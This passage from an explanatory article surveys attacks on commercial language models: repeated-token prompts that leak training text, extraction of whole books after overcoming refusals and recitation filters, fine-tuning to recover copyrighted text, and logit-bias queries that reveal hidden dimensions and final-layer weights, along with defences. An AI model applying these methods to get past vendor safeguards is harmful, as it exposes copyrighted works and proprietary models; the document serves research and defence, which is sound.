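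Even fine-tuning may fail to recover much of the memorized text. The team repeated the attack on the largest version of Meta's LLaMA 2, for which they had the weights from before chat training. Memorized text made up 4.11% of the original model's output, none of the chat version's, and 1.44% of the chat version's after fine-tuning.

### Why repetition has this effect

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues could only suggest why the attack worked. One possible explanation involved how developers prepare training data. They join many documents end to end with a special marker between them, so the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. OpenAI prevents customers from typing the marker, but the team suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect, causing the model to disregard the conversation and write as if it were starting a new web page.

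Their evidence came from LLaMA 7B, whose internals they could inspect. As a token was repeated, one of the vectors the model computes for it became steadily more similar to the vector for the marker that begins a text. This did not happen with ordinary text. The result is consistent with the idea but doesn't test it, because the researchers never removed the similarity to see whether the model stopped diverging. LLaMA 7B also didn't output any training text when it diverged.

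Yona, Shumailov and colleagues ran such a test on open models in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). Their explanation relies on attention, the step in which a model updates each token's vector using a weighted average of the vectors up to that point. In many models, the first token receives far more weight than its meaning warrants, which researchers call an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the attention units of LLaMA and other widely used models.

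To create an attention sink, a model has to detect which token is first. In LLaMA 2, the first attention layer does this indirectly. It gives more weight to tokens other than the one it is updating, but the first token can attend only to itself, which leaves a detectable trace. A few neurons in a later layer respond to this trace by making the token's vector very large, and subsequent layers then attend heavily to that token.

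Repetition defeats this check. Suppose 10 ordinary tokens come before a run of "poem", and every token gets equal weight. After 10 repetitions, half of the average still comes from the ordinary tokens. After 990, only 1% does, and the other 99% is an average of identical vectors, which is simply the vector for "poem". A "poem" standing alone at the start of a text would give almost the same result. Yona and colleagues proved this in general. For one layer, the difference between the last repeated token and a lone one is at most

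2rk·e^δ / n

where n is the number of repetitions, k the number of tokens before them, r the length of the longest vector, and δ a limit on how uneven the weights can be. Only n grows, so the difference shrinks towards zero, and the proof extends to any number of layers. The model then treats the repeated tokens as if each were the first, and its attention goes badly wrong.

When the researchers switched off the responsible neurons, the oversized vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. This worked in Llama 3, two earlier generations of LLaMA, and Mistral. They also wrote a patch that holds one neuron at its ordinary value. In their examples, a model that had previously produced unrelated text kept repeating the word as instructed once patched. The patch changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points. This is good evidence that sinks cause divergence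 in these models. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that in two other models, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, every position behaves like a sink when the input is one repeated token.

Attention sinks may not fully explain why repeated words make models diverge. Some words create no sinks in LLaMA 2 however often they repeat. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found hardly any sink at the first token when Pythia-1b processed repeated tokens, yet the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B diverged in 85.3% of tests by the team that attacked ChatGPT. Because these are different models, the comparison only hints that something else can also cause divergence.

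Models can diverge without reciting training text. All 12 open models in the 2025 study diverged, but the Pythia models recited training text in less than 0.05% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting tokens were memorized text, which came from 23 documents. Google now runs the test itself and reports a rate of roughly 0.2% in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Yona and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain how sinks lead to leaked training data. Their main example of a leak, from Pythia-12B, paraphrases a web page about 3D printing and would fail the 50-token test.

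*Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that just before a model recites memorized text, its probabilities spread over many possible next tokens for several tokens in a row, and that this happens more strongly than it does before the model produces ordinary nonsense. This pattern helps predict recitation, but it doesn't explain why an uncertain model would fall back on memorized text.

ChatGPT may also have memorized more of its training text. Nasr and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times, which makes a small model that is cheaper to run more capable. They showed that open models memorize a larger share of their data when developers train them on it repeatedly. OpenAI did not publish how it trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this explanation remains a guess for ChatGPT.

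## Whole books recovered from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues picked a book, gave a commercial model its opening words, and measured how much of the rest the model would write out. In the earlier repetition attack on ChatGPT, the attacker could not choose which text came back.

### An opening passage and repeated requests to continue

The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through their APIs between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because an earlier study had found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of them. This made extraction more likely to succeed, so the results can't show how much of a typical book could be recovered.

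For each book, the researchers gave the model the beginning of the first sentence or two and asked it to continue. They went on only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of those sentences. They then asked the model to keep going, often hundreds of times, until it refused, its output marked the end of the book, or they reached a limit on requests. In the main experiments they supplied no text beyond the opening, so any later match had to come from the model.

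Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, and the team had to overcome those refusals before it could start, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1 for the first Harry Potter book. Gemini had a different safeguard: in early trials, its API sometimes stopped returning text, citing a rule against reciting copyrighted material, and the team had to find settings that reduced these interruptions.

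As a control, the researchers tested all four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training data ended. None of the models could continue its opening. All four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel.

### How near-verbatim recall counts a match

A model may reproduce a whole chapter but change a few words. Demanding an exact match would score that chapter as a failure, so Ahmed and colleagues used a more tolerant measure called near-verbatim recall. It is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces, in order, within long matching blocks:

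1. Find runs of words that are identical in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them, then discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, then discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words that remain and divide by the length of the book.

The gaps must also be about the same length in both texts, which prevents the method from joining unrelated passages.

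Suppose a model tries to reproduce a 1,000-word story, and its output contains five matching runs:

| Run | Matching words | Gap before it | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | none | joined to B, making 90 | joined to C, making 115 |
| B | 30 | 1 word | joined to A | part of the 115 |
| C | 25 | 6 words | kept | part of the 115 |
| D | 90 | 40 words | kept | discarded |
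| E | 15 | 50 words | discarded | |

The runs contain 220 matching words, or 22% of the story, but near-verbatim recall is only 11.5% (115 of 1,000 words). Run D is excluded, although its 90 words would easily have passed the test in the ChatGPT study. The measure also doesn't count repeated passages and may miss passages that appear out of order, so it probably understates how much the model reproduced.

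Counting close variants as well as exact copies can change the result considerably. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Llama 1 13B, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so the usual exact-match test would have counted it as a failure. But the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, and at least a 36% chance of producing that text or a close variant. This calculation requires the probability of each token, so Ahmed and colleagues couldn't use it.

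### Harry Potter and the other books

The best-known results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a book of about 82,000 words. The costs below cover only the requests to continue:

| Model | Initial refusals to overcome | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
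| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

An appendix to the same paper gives slightly lower figures for this book (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%), so the decimal places mean little. By either set of figures, three of the four models reproduced most of the novel.

GPT-4.1's 4% is about 3,200 words. The model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so the low figure doesn't show that it had memorized little. The team recovered more text by restarting from the first sentence of each chapter and retrying after refusals. They also obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, but couldn't reliably get them through the API.

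Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. It reproduced 70% of *The Hobbit*, but only 2% of *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*.

Most attempts fell far short of the Harry Potter result. Recall was 10% or less in 34 of the 45 runs that got past the opening. Claude exceeded 10% on eight of its twelve books, Grok on two, Gemini only on the first Harry Potter book, and GPT-4.1 on none.

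The researchers decline to rank the vendors, and these counts don't support a ranking. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on the first Harry Potter book and kept the best one for every other book, which may partly explain why the Harry Potter count is so much higher than the rest. They also allowed Claude at least 600 requests per book and the other models 300 or fewer. A higher count could reflect more memorization, weaker safeguards or a more thorough attempt.

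The extraction of Harry Potter matters mainly because the model could not have written out the book unless its weights contained the text in some form. It is not a practical way to pirate the book, since it cost $120 and the copy was missing a few thousand words.

### Recall of 81 books after fine-tuning

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues published *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which recovered text without giving the model the opening of the book. They attacked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell to customers, and also attacked DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public. The earlier fine-tuning attack on ChatGPT had also used OpenAI's service.

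The researchers divided novels and other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They fine-tuned the models to reconstruct each excerpt from its summary, a task like that of a commercial writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 replies for each excerpt.

The study covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the team fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, they fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested books by 32 other authors, so the fine-tuning data could not have supplied the text.

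They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any reply. They excluded phrases that also appeared in the summary.

| Text compared with the book | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Replies from models tuned on Murakami, other authors' books | 48.5% |
| Replies from models tuned on the same author's other books | 35.2% |
| Replies from GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 7.4% |
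| Tuned models' replies about an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| An unrelated book | 0.9% |

The 11.1% estimates how much coverage arises by chance, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning did no better. Fine-tuning on the same author gave a lower average than fine-tuning on Murakami, but the two groups contain different books. The Murakami group includes bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and the models recalled popular books better across the study.

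The 48.5% measures coverage, which counts runs of five words or more. Claude's 95.8% for Harry Potter is not comparable because near-verbatim recall requires blocks of 100 words. Coverage also pools 100 replies per excerpt, so someone who asked once would see much less. In the tests after tuning on Murakami, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered text. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of an average book.

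The fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced much more of some books, including 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*, in runs of at least 50 words. The longest run in a single reply from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Gemini's scores are sometimes low because Google's filter blocked replies that it identified as recitation.

The summaries followed the order of the original sentences and were about half as long as the excerpts, so they might have given the text away. But across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the team found almost no relationship between how much a summary shared with the original and how long the matches were. Untuned GPT-4o, given the same kind of summaries, wrote its own version of the scenes.

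In another control, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores access to memorized text when the fine-tuning data resembles the model's original training data. This is plausible, but they ran the comparison on only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style.

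The models sometimes recited a different part of the book from the one summarized. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from these other parts. A novelist using a fine-tuned writing assistant could therefore receive someone else's sentences without asking for them.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models learned from complete pirated books and not just from excerpts on the web. All but one of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. About 90% of the recovered passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two large web collections. But when the team ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% still had no match. Most of the long passages were therefore available on the web, so it is less certain where the models got the text than that they memorized it.

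Neither this study nor the one by Ahmed and colleagues includes a model released in 2026, so they don't show how much text newer products would reproduce.

### What a known target can and cannot reveal

Choosing the book in advance lets researchers measure how much of it the model reproduces. It also makes checking easier, because they can compare the output with one book instead of searching terabytes of web text.

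The researchers already had the text they hoped to recover. Ahmed and colleagues needed the opening of each book to begin and the rest to confirm the result. Liu and colleagues needed the full text to write their summaries. Someone looking for a confidential memo would usually have neither, and if a model produced a convincing memo, they would have no original to compare it with. These experiments show that models store particular works and that customers can extract them, but not that an outsider can discover secrets.

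### Why courts care

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that training commercial systems on copyrighted works made memorization a legal question as well as a technical one. Copyright law restricts copying, so it matters both whether a model contains a copy of a book and whether it outputs one. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Google made a similar claim, and extraction experiments test both companies' statements.

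In Germany, the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced by chance. Because simple prompts, such as a request for a named song's chorus, were enough to retrieve them, the court held that the model's weights contained a copy. RTÉ reported that GEMA was entitled to compensation for the copies in both the models and ChatGPT's answers.

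That judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) expects that it could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In July 2026, the same regional court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company, in a case over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard some of the academic research on extraction. They compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which store an approximate version of a picture or recording. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages. England's High Court had taken a different view of the image generator Stable Diffusion in November 2025, finding in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the model did not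 store its training data.

In June 2025, US judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama on the authors' books could be fair use, an exception to copyright. Both judges noted that the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. The *Bartz* judge declined to excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled with the authors. In *Kadrey*, Meta won only a partial judgment, which decided the fair-use question but did not end the case.

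The book experiments came after those rulings and provide the kind of evidence that was missing, though not for the works and models in dispute. Liu and colleagues argue that such evidence could weaken a fair-use defence. When US courts allowed Google to scan whole books for its search service, they relied partly on the security that kept readers from obtaining the full text. The US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to AI in May 2025, writing that effective limits on a model's output count in the developer's favour. If a customer can remove those limits by fine-tuning the model on Virginia Woolf's writing, a court might consider them inadequate.

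A vendor could argue that a customer who works around its safeguards is responsible for the result, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that such deliberate effort may matter legally. The argument is stronger for Claude, which refused the first Harry Potter request, than for Gemini and Grok, which did not. It would be weak against the Munich evidence, which came from asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics.

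## The hidden dimension of OpenAI's models calculated from API output

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied small commercial models by treating their predictions as equations and solving for the weights. The same kind of algebra works on the last layer of a large language model, though nobody can copy a whole one this way. Carlini and colleagues worked out the method for the last layer in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized that OpenAI's and Google's APIs returned enough information. They then calculated the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and copied the last layer of two of them.

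### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

By the time a language model has processed a prompt x, it has reduced it to a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(x). The length h is the hidden dimension. The model turns this list into logits using a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds up the results. In matrix notation, the full set of logits z is

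z = W g(x)

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden dimension, h. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimensions of Meta's first LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. Because a model computes a logit for every token from only h numbers, the logits can't all vary independently. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Yang and colleagues had already described this "softmax bottleneck" as a limit on what language models can express. The attacks of 2024 used it to learn about models behind an API.

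Suppose a model has only five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The table shows its weights and the logits it computes for three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, g = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the column for prompt 3 equals the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1. The column for any fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two, because any pair of hidden numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). So all the outputs lie in one plane, even though each has five coordinates. In a model with hidden dimension h, the outputs lie in an h-dimensional subspace.

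To find h, the attacker collects logits for more than h prompts and uses singular value decomposition to count how many of the columns are independent. This standard technique finds perpendicular directions in the data and gives each one a singular value, which measures how much the data extend in that direction. For the three columns above, the singular values are 9.49, 4.47 and 0. Two are above zero, so h is 2. With only two prompts, both singular values would be above zero, and the attacker couldn't tell whether another prompt would add a third.

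Computers round numbers, so the leftover singular values are tiny but not zero. Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where one singular value was many times larger than the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with the number of prompts until it leveled off at about 2,048.

Without errors in the data, this count can't exceed the hidden dimension h, but it can fall short if the model hardly uses some of its dimensions. GPT-2 Small has a hidden dimension of 768, but the attack gave 757 because the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at its default numerical precision. The other 11 dimensions appeared at higher precision, though the model barely used them.

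### Rebuilding the logits from a few log-probabilities

No commercial API that the team knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens. The log-probability of token i is

logp_i = z_i − log N

where N is the sum of e^z over all tokens. Since N is the same for every token, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The attacker's problem is to see tokens outside the top five.

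Logit bias solves this problem. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five, and leaves the likeliest token, r, alone. The bias changes N, but it changes it equally for both tokens:

logp_i = z_i + B − log N

logp_r = z_r − log N

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

z_i − z_r = logp_i − logp_r − B

In the toy model, token C has the highest logit for prompt 1. Suppose the API returns only two log-probabilities, and token D's is not one of them. After adding a bias of 10 to D, the attacker receives −0.0015 for D and −7.0015 for C. The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias leaves −3, which is D's logit minus C's.

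The attacker can recover only differences between logits this way, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker can still find h, because measuring every logit against one fixed token is equivalent to subtracting that token's row from every row of W, and the resulting table has h columns too.

One of the five tokens in each reply is the reference token r, so each query gives four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension h requires logits for slightly more than h tokens. For a model with h = 4,096, this takes about 4 million queries in total, compared with about 100 million for the whole vocabulary. The team reduced the number further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token, so that a single query returned log-probabilities at several positions.

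The attack also works without log-probabilities, using a method that *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had described. If the API always outputs the token with the highest logit, the attacker can use binary search to find the smallest bias on token i that makes the API output it. That bias equals the gap between token i's logit and the highest logit. Each query halves the range in which the gap can lie, so the number of queries per logit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the starting range to the desired precision.

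Carlini and colleagues made this search faster by biasing many tokens at once. Whichever token the model outputs, its biased logit must be at least as high as every other biased logit, so a single reply narrows the range for many tokens. They measured the cost of several methods:

| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
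| Top log-probability only | Lower one token at a time | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| The chosen token only | Simple binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| The chosen token only | Many tokens biased at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The method in the second row works even if customers can only lower a token's logit by 1. Lowering the logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase gives the probability of the lowered token. The increase is often very small, which explains the poor precision.

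An attack of this kind can't improve much on 3.7 queries per logit. OpenAI let customers bias up to 300 tokens at a time, and a reply that picks one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. The team calculated that any such attack would need about three queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision.

### Why the last layer comes out transformed

The same decomposition gives a version of W. If Q is the table of all collected logits, with one column per prompt, and H is the table of hidden vectors, then Q = WH. Singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values. After dropping the directions with negligible singular values,

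UΣ = QV = W(HV) = WG

The attacker can compute UΣ, which has one row per token and h columns, like W. But the h-by-h matrix G = HV depends on the hidden vectors, which the attacker never sees, so the attack recovers W multiplied by an unknown G.

More queries can't determine W exactly. In the toy model, if you double the first column of W and halve the first number in every hidden vector, all the logits stay the same. The same is true if you multiply W by any invertible matrix G and each hidden vector g by G⁻¹, since (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg. The team proved that in standard transformers, someone could adjust the earlier layers to match a different version of W, so two models with different last layers would give identical answers to every query.

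Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer. Apart from a small numerical adjustment, the rescaled vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. The last layer's weight matrix, W, stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipsoid, whose shape shows how W stretches each direction. W is then known up to a rotation or reflection, which has about half as many unknown numbers as an arbitrary matrix G. Carlini and colleagues got this to work on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

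Recovering the ellipsoid from a commercial model would be far more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that collecting enough outputs would cost $1,056 for Babbage-002, OpenAI's smallest available model, $150,699 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The attacker would then have to fit the ellipsoid to those outputs, and the computing time for the paper's method grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension h. Extrapolating from small models, the paper estimates a running time of thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that such extrapolations give only a rough idea.

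### Results on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues also considered Google's PaLM-2 vulnerable, but only OpenAI gave them advance permission to attack its models. They report these results:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
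| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team spent less than $20 on everything it extracted from Ada and Babbage. The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for extracting the full layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the Instruct model. Attacking the chat model costs four times as much, partly because the service adds about seven tokens to every query and charges for them.

The paper's main text states that both attacks worked on all five models, but the notes to its results indicate that the team ran the full-layer attack only on Ada and Babbage. The team skipped the other three to keep their weights secure, so the last three figures in the final column are calculations.

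To check a stolen layer, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix G that brought it closest to the real layer, W, and measured the remaining error. A good fit is meaningful because W has far more rows than columns, so each column of G has only h adjustable numbers but must satisfy one equation per vocabulary token. The error for Ada and Babbage was at most 0.0007 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized layer in the team's tests on open models.

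OpenAI, which had the actual figures, confirmed that the hidden dimensions the researchers calculated were exact. Their method had given 757 for GPT-2 Small instead of the true 768, and someone without the true figure could not have known it was wrong. OpenAI had retired or was about to retire Ada and Babbage, and it agreed to let the team publish the dimensions of the three older models. The researchers deleted the data they had collected.

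### A published estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California independently found the same weakness and published in the same month. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden dimension of 4,096. They had no confirmation of this figure from OpenAI.

The attack was harder because the API returned slightly different log-probabilities when the researchers repeated a query. They suspected that OpenAI was running copies of the model on different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left two tokens unbiased in every query. On any one copy, the difference between those two tokens' log-probabilities stays the same whatever biases are applied to other tokens, so it identifies the copy that answered. With this method, they could learn only three new logits per query instead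 of four, and they had to keep querying until one copy had supplied the full set.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096 for two reasons. Faulty outputs can only add dimensions, so the raw count was probably too high. Developers also usually set the hidden dimension to a power of two, and the nearest is 4,096.

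The point about errors is sound, and it supports an upper limit of about 4,650. But around 500 of the outputs would have to be faulty for a true dimension of 4,096 to be measured as 4,600, and the team did not identify any. The argument from powers of two is weak because other models have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found a dimension of 1,536 for OpenAI's Babbage-002, and two of the four LLaMA models have dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656.

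The team suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 7 billion parameters, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 do. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The estimate therefore depends on guesses about both the hidden dimension and the design.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the 0125 snapshot, but OpenAI confirmed the dimensions of the 1106 snapshot and the Instruct model, so even someone who knows the confirmed figures can't use them to settle the question.

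### Using the subspace to detect a changed model

Finlayson and colleagues treated calculating the hidden dimension as one of several uses for the subspace. They were more interested in using the subspace itself to let customers check what a vendor was selling them.

Every output of the toy model satisfies three equations: C = A + B, D = 2A − B and E = B − A. A different W would give different equations. If a customer receives the logits 1, 2, 4, 0 and 1, this W can't have produced them, because C should be 3. With a real model, the customer collects enough outputs to span the subspace, then tries to write a new output as a combination of them. If no combination matches it, the last layer has changed.

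The team tested the idea on Pythia-70M, whose developers published many versions saved during training. An output from one version fitted only the subspace of that version and not those of the versions saved just before and after it. They proposed reading changes in a commercial model as follows:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
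| Different logits, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| A small, structured change in the subspace | A LoRA update, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| A different subspace | Full fine-tuning or a new model |

They did not catch a vendor making such a change, and they left the algorithm for recognizing a LoRA change to future work. Price is another obstacle. They estimated that collecting the subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $512 if replies were consistent and $2,724 if replies varied as OpenAI's did.

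A customer who only wants to know whether the model behind an API has changed can track its log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token of output and compared the average log-probabilities over time. This detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods for auditing an API.

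The subspace is also poor proof that an output came from the model, because anyone who has extracted it can make up outputs that fit it. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in a 2025 paper checking outputs against the model's ellipsoid instead. Outputs that fit the ellipsoid are much harder to forge, for the same reason that the ellipsoid is hard to extract.

### Why the attack stops at one layer and what the layer is worth

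The attack depends on W being linear, which means that a combination of hidden vectors produces the same combination of logits. The layers before it are not linear. For example, many networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs to that step are 3 and −2, the outputs are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. But if the inputs are added first, the output is 1. Carlini and colleagues say that a single step of this kind is enough to break the attack, and that they probably can't extend the attack to the whole model.

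Earlier researchers had recovered several layers of small networks by making tiny changes to the inputs and watching the outputs. This method doesn't work on a language model, which accepts only whole tokens. It also needs more precise outputs than commercial APIs provide.

A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 410 million weights in W, roughly 6% of a model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker can't generate text with these weights alone, because W only converts hidden vectors into logits and the rest of the model produces those vectors. Carlini and colleagues found "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer.

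Information about the models' design may be worth more to a competitor. The hidden dimension usually rises with the total number of parameters, so it gives a rough idea of a model's size and how it compares with the vendor's other models. The same logits also showed which of two common methods Ada and Babbage use to rescale their hidden vectors. Only one of the methods removes a dimension, and if a model uses it, the dimension count drops by one after the average output is subtracted.

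Knowing the subspace also reduces the queries and computing needed for other attacks that were already possible. An attacker who knows it can calculate all the logits from about h of them. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this cuts the number of queries needed for a full output from 25,000 to about 800. *Language Model Inversion* used full outputs to reconstruct hidden prompts, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) used the low-dimensional structure to do the same with a much more compact input.

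### What each defence does to the cost

Removing logit bias stops every version of the attack described in the two 2024 papers, but customers use it to ban unwanted words or keep output in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would still allow some of these uses. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable.

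OpenAI and Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities. An OpenAI customer reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. An attacker must then search using the chosen token alone, which takes about 15 times as many queries per logit by the measurements above. Carlini and colleagues put the overall increase in cost at about ten times. With the simpler search, Finlayson and colleagues' cost estimate for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from $512 to $16,384, which a determined company could still afford.

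Adding noise to the logits sounds like an easy remedy, but many kinds of noise fail. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, worked through several:

- The same noise on every prompt shifts all the outputs together and leaves the dimension visible.
- Fresh noise on every reply averages out if the attacker repeats each query, and about 40 repetitions were enough in their tests.
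- Multiplying all the logits for a prompt by a random number keeps them in the same subspace. This ruined the text of the open model Mistral-7B without hiding its hidden dimension.

Sorting the noise to follow the order of the logits protects the quality of the text. In tests, the sorted noise revealed the hidden dimension even with the logits removed, because the order of the tokens carries enough information.

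The defence that worked was adding noise calculated from the hidden vector with a secret key. Repeating a prompt gives the same noise, so an attacker can't average it away, and different prompts get unrelated noise. Before adding the noise, Boyle and colleagues applied a transformation that keeps the logits in order and makes the model's choices less sensitive to the noise. They report that this version resisted every attack they tried, with little loss of quality. They designed those attacks themselves, so an outsider might still find one that works. Honest customers would also get less accurate log-probabilities.

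A vendor can also defend against the attack by changing the model. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding columns to W and feeding them small random numbers. This doesn't make the attack more expensive, but it makes it return the wrong dimension. A more thorough change would put a nonlinear step between two final layers, with more values passing between them than there are tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer alone would have more than 10 billion weights.

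Limiting how many biased queries a customer can make about each prompt would help only if the vendor could recognize one attacker using many accounts. The vendor would also have to set the limit without regard to the real hidden dimension, or the limit would reveal that dimension.

### What current APIs still expose

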